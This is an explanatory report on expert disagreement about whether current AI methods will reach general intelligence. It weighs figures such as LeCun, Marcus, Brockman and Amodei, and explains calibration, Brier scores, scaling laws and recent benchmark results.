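# Expert disagreement about AI progress, and how confident experts are entitled to be

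## The disagreement, and how confidence is measured

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the methods behind today's systems will lead to machines that match humans across nearly all intellectual work. Such disagreement is normal in a young field, but it is less normal that equally qualified people on both sides often speak as if the matter were settled.

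Two statements from the autumn of 2026 show the pattern. On 16 September Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a post that intelligence is no longer what holds AI models back from far outdoing people in every field, and that they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). If that is all they need, then LLMs were a viable path after all, so the two men cannot both be right, at least if they mean the same thing by intelligence.

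Both are AI insiders. LeCun spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, where Wang now runs AI, and left to found a firm that works on a different kind of system (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). They drew opposite lessons from the same event, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had produced with Claude. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software have confirmed the proof, though no paper yet explains it in ordinary language (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On the day Wang reacted to the proof, LeCun answered a similar post by Elon Musk by asking why cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the proof amazing but denied that it meant human-level AI had arrived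 (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*).

### What the two sides are claiming

"Current approaches" means large neural networks that developers train with large amounts of data and computation, then improve through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described most of this sequence in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Pre-training comes first and produces a base model that has learned a great deal about the world. The model then practises solving problems through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. A last round of training shapes how it behaves with users. Developers also let the model work at length before it answers, and connect it to a web browser, code editor or whole desktop.

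The claim that all this "will work" can mean different things. The boldest version is that scaling alone will be enough, with more data and computation but no change in method. LeCun's best-known objection was once aimed at this version. In early 2025 he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view*, contrasted this remark with the optimism of company leaders. LeCun's statement in Paris goes further and rules out LLMs as a path altogether.

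A more moderate version, roughly Brockman's position, holds that scaling will succeed with modest changes. He counts speech and image generation as extensions of OpenAI's GPT models, but puts the company's video models on a different branch of the technology. LeCun's preferred design, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word, would presumably be on a different branch too. If a system reached human level in 2030 by combining a very large language model with a component of LeCun's kind, each camp could claim to have been right, because nobody has agreed in advance on how to judge such a case.

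Someone can also think that current approaches work very well but will never become general. Dina reports that LeCun grants that LLMs are useful. Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and does nothing else. Impressive products therefore do not refute either man's view. Brockman readily says that today's models are superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones, so silly mistakes do not refute his view either.

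In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary a good deal. Brockman told Kantrowitz that text models are going to reach AGI and that the question is "definitively answered". By AGI he meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. LeCun could accept that forecast and still deny that such a system has human-like intelligence, because his standard includes the physical world. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him on robots that cannot do what an eight-year-old does without prior training. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, uses a more modest standard and thinks AGI already exists. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion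 dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Surveys need a stricter definition. The research group AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Wording still matters a great deal, since the median dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart in the group's 2023 survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite that gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models and checked by staff. They do not think better definitions would end the argument, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when the definition stays fixed.

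Three groups could count as experts on AI progress. People who build AI know how the systems behave in training and have often seen models that the public has not. Cognitive scientists such as Marcus know more about the human intelligence that AI is supposed to match. Forecasters may know less about either subject, but some have a documented record of accurate predictions, which takes a separate skill. The best known are superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics and economics.

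These groups overlap, and members of the same group don't all hold the same view. Marcus founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. LeCun is clearly a builder. The Decoder, reporting Brockman's claim, named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind alongside LeCun among those who doubt that language models alone will be enough. Deciding to trust the builders therefore doesn't settle which view to accept, because builders disagree with each other.

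### Opinion, credence and assertion

People tend to confuse an expert's opinion, credence and assertions. An opinion is the side the expert takes, for example on whether current approaches will reach AGI. A credence is the probability the expert assigns to a claim. Two researchers who both think current approaches will reach AGI may hold that opinion at 55% and at 98%, and for most practical purposes the first is closer to a mild sceptic at 45% than to the second. An assertion is what the expert says in public, which can express more or less confidence than their credence.

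None of the statements above came with a probability, so we can only guess at the speakers' credences. Their wording also suggests varying levels of confidence. In a single post, Wang used "clearly" for his claim that models will have the intelligence to take over AI research entirely, but only "likely" for his claim that AI will do more than anyone else to advance almost every field. Brockman called the question of text models settled. Minutes later, when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on them, he answered "absolutely, yes" and said that in this field one has to make a bet. People do not usually describe a settled matter as a bet, but it is unclear from the transcript whether his credence is nearer 85% than 100% or he was thinking of lost opportunities rather than failure.

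Numbers can mislead too. Brockman also said that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. That figure estimates how much of the work is done, though it is easy to mistake for a credence that OpenAI will succeed. Someone who thinks the work is three-quarters done could be nearly certain that the last quarter will succeed, or could think it impossible.

Some phrasings commit the speaker to almost nothing. In early 2025 Barfield quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". Someone might say "could" whether they thought the probability was 60% or 3%. Many readers will have taken the statement as a prediction, though no outcome could have shown it wrong.

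Investment is also an imperfect measure of confidence. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026), LeCun's new firm has raised a reported $1 billion, and Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment this year, largely on AI infrastructure. Such sums show that somebody takes an idea seriously, but an investor who gives an approach a one-in-five chance can still back it if success would repay the stake twenty times over.

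### Calibration, overprecision and the Brier score

To tell whether someone is too confident, we need to compare the probabilities they stated with known outcomes. Forecasters say a question *resolves* when its answer becomes known and they can score the forecasts on it.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often her claims come true. If she is calibrated, about 80% of the claims she gave an 80% probability come true, as do about 30% of those she gave 30%. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single forecast was calibrated.

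A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on nine in ten of his "90%" days and one in ten of the others, which also comes to 30% overall. He is just as well calibrated but far more informative, because he can tell wet days from dry ones. Similarly, an AI expert who knows that about half the questions on a list will come out "yes" can be well calibrated and appear humble by answering 50% to all of them, without being able to tell which ones will.

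The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and her rival averages 0.09.

The same arithmetic penalizes excessive confidence. Suppose that 70% of announcements that some AI capability will arrive within two years come true (the figure is invented). An expert who gives every such claim a 95% probability receives a penalty of (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, when a claim comes true and (0.95 − 0)², or 0.9025, when it fails. Her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. A colleague who always says 70% receives 0.09 for each claim that comes true and 0.49 for each that fails, for a lower average of 0.21.

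| Stated probability | Cost if the claim comes true | Cost if it fails | Average cost when 70% come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a share *q* of the claims come true and the expert gives every claim the probability *p*, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the same whatever *p* the expert chooses. The second comes from stating the wrong probability, and it grows with the square of the error.

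The expert who says 95% is on the right side of the question 70% of the time, but she still scores worse than someone who says 50% to everything. She does better than her more careful colleague on seven claims out of ten, so anyone who remembers her successes and forgets the size of her losses will think she is the better forecaster, and she may think so too.

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is right. It appears in probabilities too close to 0 or 1 and in ranges that are too narrow. If a researcher gives a range of years for each of twenty milestones and is 80% sure of each range, about sixteen of the ranges should contain the true date. If only eight do, she was far too confident in them.

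Overprecision is easy to confuse with optimism, which is about the direction in which a belief leans. Optimism here means expecting fast progress, whether or not one welcomes it. Wang expects it and is alarmed by it, while LeCun doubts LLMs but is cheerful about AI in general. An enthusiast who says 60% where 50% would have been right is slightly too optimistic, but is far from claiming certainty. A pessimist can be badly overprecise, since being sure that something will never work takes as much evidence as being sure that it will. If a sceptic gives each of fifty predicted advances a 2% chance, about one should happen. If ten do, the sceptic has made the same kind of mistake as an enthusiast who gives all fifty a 98% chance and sees ten fail.

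One failed prediction, however, rarely proves much. Of the claims to which a calibrated person gives 90%, one in ten should fail. If she makes ten independent claims at 90%, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. Four or more failures would suggest poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly in only about one in eighty such sets. A single failure matters more when the stated confidence is extreme. At 99% it should raise doubts, and at 100% it shows that the certainty was unwarranted.

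The same caution applies to correct predictions. Marcus predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would underwhelm, and R&D World gives him credit for it, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that his confidence in his other claims is justified. Several correct predictions may not be much stronger evidence if they all follow from one underlying view, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. Ten such predictions can provide little more information than two.

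Hardly any forecasts about AGI itself can be scored. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The claim that current approaches will fail is also hard to test, because without a deadline it can go unconfirmed and unrefuted for decades. LeCun did give a deadline in Paris, where he said that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, but not within three years. That prediction can be checked in September 2029, provided people agree by then on what would count. Scoring it would also require knowing whether he was 75% or 99% confident.

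## Two confident views: current approaches will succeed, or they will fail

Both camps have serious arguments, but a good argument can still leave plenty of room for error. Most of the arguments in this dispute support 70% confidence at least as well as 99%.

### Why the company leaders expect success

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", according to TIME. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A month later, in a post that Barfield quotes, he wrote less boldly that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

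Amodei tends to make his forecasts conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two, we are "likely" to get powerful AI, which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Lawfare quotes him as conceding that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence. A condition like this lowers the overall probability. Someone who is 85% sure that the trend will continue, and 85% sure that powerful AI will follow if it does, should be only about 72% sure of getting powerful AI by this route.

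So a good deal depends on the scaling laws. During pre-training a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), data and computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula of this kind:

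L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because even a perfect model cannot always guess the next word. Making N and D each ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation, and reduces the terms containing N and D to 46% and 52% of their former size. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore roughly halves the avoidable loss, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase.

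This regularity gave companies good reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better before they paid to train it. But the formula only predicts how well a model will predict text. It doesn't cover the ability to run a business or invent a theory of physics, and it doesn't identify a value of L at which a model would be AGI. Amodei describes scaling laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", which goes well beyond what either paper established. His claim also assumes that general ability improves as loss falls, and that it improves fast enough.

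Brockman offered something like this premise when he told Kantrowitz that deep learning finds the rules that generated the data, so a model can apply them in new contexts. This view has some support. To predict the last page of a detective story well, a model would have to work out who did it, and language models have picked up many abilities nobody set out to teach them. But the view generalises from the abilities that have appeared so far, and it could hold for programming and fail for, say, deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

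The formula also assumes a supply of data. NDTV quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge by about 2024. Models kept improving after that, in part because developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the formula does not cover. Brockman thinks the stages of training multiply each other's effects, since a better base model learns faster from its own mistakes. When company leaders speak of a decade of scaling, they are therefore describing several trends, with developers finding something new to scale as the old one became harder. Those past switches could be a reason for optimism about the next one, but they do not guarantee it.

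Marcus makes this objection more bluntly. In a talk that R&D World reports, he said scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's Law, "and Moore's Law ran out". Moore's Law did run out, but only after holding for decades. The comparison shows that the scaling trend can end, but not when, and if it ended after AGI arrived, that would not support Marcus's case.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but programs with less built-in knowledge and much more computation for search or learning eventually overtook them. To people who accept Sutton's argument,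 the objection that LLMs lack some component of the human mind sounds like the objections that proved wrong in every earlier case.

The essay is strong evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge but much weaker evidence for LLMs, because a method can beat hand-built rules and then lose to another general method that uses computation better. Sutton thinks this will happen to LLMs. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that LLMs imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. R&D World treats his position as a reversal, but the two views are consistent. LLMs use enormous amounts of computation, but much of the information in them comes from human writing, and Sutton had warned in 2019 against systems that merely contain what people have already discovered.

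Supporters also point out that neural networks have repeatedly done things critics said they could not do. François Chollet, a former Google researcher, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that memorised answers would not help. Language models did badly on them until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. Chollet wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

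A record of cleared hurdles should raise our confidence that current approaches will succeed, but it justifies near-certainty only once very few hurdles remain, and nobody knows how many do. Suppose that twenty hurdles (an invented number) lie between the first language models and AGI, and that models meet them one at a time. The optimistic hypothesis is that models will clear all twenty. The pessimistic hypothesis is that exactly one will stop them, and that it is equally likely to be any of the twenty. Under the optimistic hypothesis, models are certain to clear the first ten, while under the pessimistic one the probability is one half. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the optimistic hypothesis should therefore be at 67% after ten hurdles and 91% after eighteen. The record may also look stronger than it is, because we tend to remember the hurdles that models cleared.

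### What the results of 2025 and 2026 add

The evidence for success has become much stronger in the past two years. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test to grow out of Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into small game-like environments where it must discover the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's reports *ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (both 2026), the best score by a leading model rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

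The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and manages, for example, what information it can see. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the higher score relied on a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use, while the lower one relied on a neutral harness. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one also helps show what current approaches can do, since those approaches include tools and surrounding software, but part of the credit then belongs to the engineers who built the harness. Even the lower figure is a remarkable rise from 0.5% six months earlier. Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as human solvers, which is evidence against the claim that these systems cannot learn efficiently in new situations.

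The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had tested and a meaningful step change. The foundation still says a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

The evidence from mathematics is similar. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of problems across the whole FrontierMath collection. But no plausible correction explains a rise that large, and the proof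 of the Riemann Hypothesis was a further advance.

People most often extrapolate from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long human testers take to do a set of tasks, and a model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

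If the trend continued at that pace, getting from a working week to a working year would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months, which would bring us to the summer of 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the same point would come in early 2030, so a difference of a few months in the doubling time moves the date by more than a year and a half. The trend also may not continue at all, and a year-long task on METR's list may not resemble a year of somebody's job.

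The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. In this analysis, tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the impression of one steady exponential, but it does not obviously favour the sceptics, since the best models are now far past 30 minutes and have kept improving in the range where longer tasks are harder.

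A bigger problem is which tasks METR can include. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of new, more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models improve quickly at programming and mathematics because a computer can check their answers, which lets them practise on a huge scale. Choosing a research direction is much harder to practise because the feedback is vague or takes years.

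Brockman accepts the diagnosis but isn't pessimistic. He told Kantrowitz that developers had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure, and that they are widening the range by having AI grade work against a rubric. He conceded that it is hard to grade a poem. The approach depends on models judging well in areas where nobody can check them, which is more or less what METR tested with the philosophical arguments. The result counts against Brockman's plan in its present form, though METR tested only one task and one generation of models.

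In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that the trend describes real work even now. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that models there handle much shorter tasks than METR-based projections imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than those projections predicted. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual research work, which is closer than a benchmark to what experts disagree about. Naam also calls AI's capabilities impressive and the forecasters often stunningly accurate.

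Another argument for success is that even if LLMs lack something important, they may help researchers find it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

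The estimate is less solid than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence again concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration convincing, but grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as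 they would be without AI. That figure and the estimate cover different periods, but the wide gap between them suggests that the staff were overestimating, or that most of the extra output does not turn into better models.

Faster progress on current approaches brings AGI closer only if those approaches can lead to it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Amodei himself said models cannot yet build their successors without people, though they could become able to in the near future. If Claude helped to invent the kind of system LeCun proposes, and that system reached AGI, both camps could again claim to have been right.

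All this justifies a good deal of confidence that current approaches will go much further, particularly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. To justify Brockman's "definitively answered", we would also need either a reason why skill at those tasks must carry over to other tasks or direct evidence that it has. The direct evidence from November suggests that it has not.

### Why LeCun and Marcus expect failure

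LeCun's main argument is that intelligence requires a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He thinks text is a poor source for one because writers rarely describe what every reader already knows about how objects behave. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs of the time.

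The calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence. Vision on that scale therefore cannot be necessary, although blind people do have touch and movement, which LLMs lack. The more important premise is that predicting text does not produce a world model, and experiments on this conflict. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map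 they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets, and the network's accuracy fell to about two thirds when they closed 1% of the real streets.

So prediction can produce a world model, or something that only looks like one until conditions change. This weakness is a good reason to doubt that text alone will be enough. It would justify certainty that current approaches will fail only if larger networks and richer training could never fix it, and neither experiment tested that.

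LeCun has also made an argument that would nearly justify certainty if it were sound. An LLM writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, this chance is about 37% for a hundred tokens and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. In lectures in 2023, he concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

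The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they notice and correct some of their mistakes. If the formula described them, longer reasoning would make them worse, and they would almost certainly fail at a week-long task. LeCun could reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning are the redesign he was asking for. If so, his argument was correct about the models of 2023 but has little bearing on current approaches.

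Marcus's argument starts with how neural networks generalise. He has said since 1998 that they do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that do not. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. A person who saw these examples would conclude that the rule is "copy" and would copy 1111 correctly. The network learned that the last digit is always 0, so it got odd numbers wrong.

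One could object that today's networks have seen nearly everything, including odd numbers. Marcus answers that the real world keeps producing cases nobody has seen, and LeCun makes the same point about self-driving cars. Both are right that networks are still weak at handling unfamiliar cases. But ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure this weakness directly, and performance on that test improved enormously within six months. A sceptic can reasonably say that small games are a narrow sort of novelty, but that is a more modest claim than Marcus's original one.

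Marcus also argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while an LLM does only one of the things a mind does, predicting sequences. He would combine neural networks with other components, such as programs that manipulate explicit symbols. But even if the mind does have parts, a machine might reach the same results differently, or develop specialised parts inside a single network during training. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that models which write and run code are hybrids of the kind he had long recommended. He therefore sees their success as evidence for his view, but it is also evidence for Brockman's if tools count as part of current approaches, as Brockman holds.

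Marcus's certainty also depends partly on his definition of AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he writes that "we won't see AGI this decade". He is responding to two statements by Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away and, some months later, that it might come in 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus endorses the slower estimate and the definition that came with it, which requires an AGI to have every human cognitive capability, including the ability to devise something like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and to match elite athletes in physical skill. No single human meets this standard, and it is fairly safe to say that no machine will meet it by the end of 2029. That is compatible with Brockman's forecast, which is about work done on a computer.

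Hassabis doubts that language models alone will be enough to reach AGI, as The Decoder noted, but he still expects it around 2030. An expert can therefore doubt the current method and still predict an early date, if they expect researchers to find the missing pieces soon.

Sceptics generally respond to the results of 2025 and 2026 by saying that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. Developers can aim at a benchmark once it exists, its problems have clear answers, and a system can excel at it while failing at things that any office worker manages. METR's judgement tasks and Naam's data support the sceptics on this. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a score as proof of AGI, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that current approaches will fail, because it shows only that the question is still open. Sceptics who give this reply to every new result, without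 saying what would count as evidence of general intelligence, make their claim impossible to test.

Most of what the sceptics point to is true of present systems, but this does not show that it will be true of future ones. Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed researchers and found that they often agree that a limitation exists but disagree about whether it is permanent. Being sure that it is permanent would require something like a proof. The best candidate was LeCun's formula, which rests on an assumption that does not hold for later models.

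### Sutton, Chollet and Karpathy

Marcus likes to cite other well-known skeptics, particularly Sutton. R&D World reports a message in which Sutton praises him for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs". But LLM skeptics do not all have the same objections, and some of their proposed remedies are incompatible.

Sutton objects that LLMs have no goal in the world and do not keep learning from experience after training. He wants systems that learn more and have less human knowledge built in, so he would presumably dislike Marcus's symbolic components even more than he dislikes LLMs. He isn't a sceptic about AI in general, and said in the interview with Patel that digital intelligence or technologically augmented people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

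Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so for him a high score means little if it took vast amounts of practice. Of the three, he most visibly changed his assessment in response to a result, when o3 did well on his puzzles. He wrote in one post that intuitions about AI would have to change to account for the result, and that he did not think o3 was AGI.

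Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is closer to the optimists. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents lack several things they need. For example, they cannot remember what they are told as a new employee would, and they are not good enough at using computers. He considered these problems difficult but solvable, and estimated that the work would take ten years. LeCun lists some of the same defects and concludes that the whole approach is a dead end. Since the two men largely agree about what is missing, LeCun must also be confident that nobody will be able to add it to an LLM, and he has the least evidence for that part of his view. Karpathy gave his estimate before the results of 2026, some of which bear directly on his list.

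### What each side says would change its mind

Chollet gave the clearest answer in his post on o3, where he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding, but anyone can check it by trying to invent such a task, and his colleagues keep doing so.

In a 2022 open letter to Musk, Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029: watch a film and say accurately what is going on, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. He said he would accept that AGI had arrived if AI could do three of them. Only the cooking needs a robot, so AI could do three without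 making any progress in the physical world. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't settle the item about proofs, because it was already in machine-checkable form. In late 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would manage eight out of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

LeCun has given dates for his predictions rather than conditions that would change his mind. Besides his three-year forecast in Paris, he predicted in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. If the leading systems still use them that way in January 2030, he will have been wrong, though he could maintain that those systems lack human-like intelligence. He has not said whether he would change his mind if a robot that ran on a language model matched an eight-year-old.

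On the other side, Amodei's condition gives a rough test of his forecast. If progress stalls before the middle of 2028, the premise fails, and if progress continues until then without producing anything like a country of geniuses, the inference fails. Brockman told Kantrowitz that it was "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years, or by about the spring of 2028. When Astra launched in September 2026, he went further and suggested that people may look back on "about this time" as the moment when AGI was created. He has not named a result that would persuade him that text models fall short. He also told Kantrowitz that where to draw the line for AGI is currently more a matter of "vibe" than of science, which will make it hard to hold him to the date.

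## The view that nobody can yet know

Some people conclude from this dispute that neither camp can know what it claims to know. *Bulls vs Bears*, a February 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, defends a "Massive Uncertainty thesis", the view that no one has much idea where AI is heading and that it may be many years before anything important changes. It adds that the presence of highly confident people on opposite sides only strengthens the thesis. That inference is weak because one side could have good reasons and the other bad ones. A better case for uncertainty starts from the evidence available to both sides.

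Someone can say that nobody yet knows whether current approaches will reach AGI and still put the probability at 70%. The view rules out probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which phrases like "definitively answered" and "dead end" suggest.

### What the evidence leaves open

Scaling laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but we have no theory of which abilities will come with the improvement. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a forum post, contrasts this with physics, where precise mathematics describes an electron. People who design neural networks have useful rules of thumb, but they find out what works largely by trying things. Some of their findings contradicted the textbook view that a model with so many adjustable numbers would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Chollet admitted in Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*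 that ten years earlier no one had expected such simple methods to do so well at machine perception. If nobody foresaw this progress, we should be wary of anyone who claims to know where it will stop.

One reader of the forum post objected that understanding how a program works is not enough to forecast where the field will go. Fifty years ago, AI researchers wrote their programs' rules by hand and understood them far better than anyone understands a neural network today, yet it would have been a mistake to trust their dates for AGI. This weakens the post's argument that experts in particular deserve less trust because they lack a theory, though it gives no reason to be more confident in anyone else.

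Experts also don't agree on what general intelligence requires. Marcus thinks a machine needs explicit symbols. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, argued that such networks will overcome their shortcomings without symbolic AI, according to The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021). Without agreement on the requirements, we cannot say how much work is left, and estimates such as Brockman's 70 to 80% have no firm basis.

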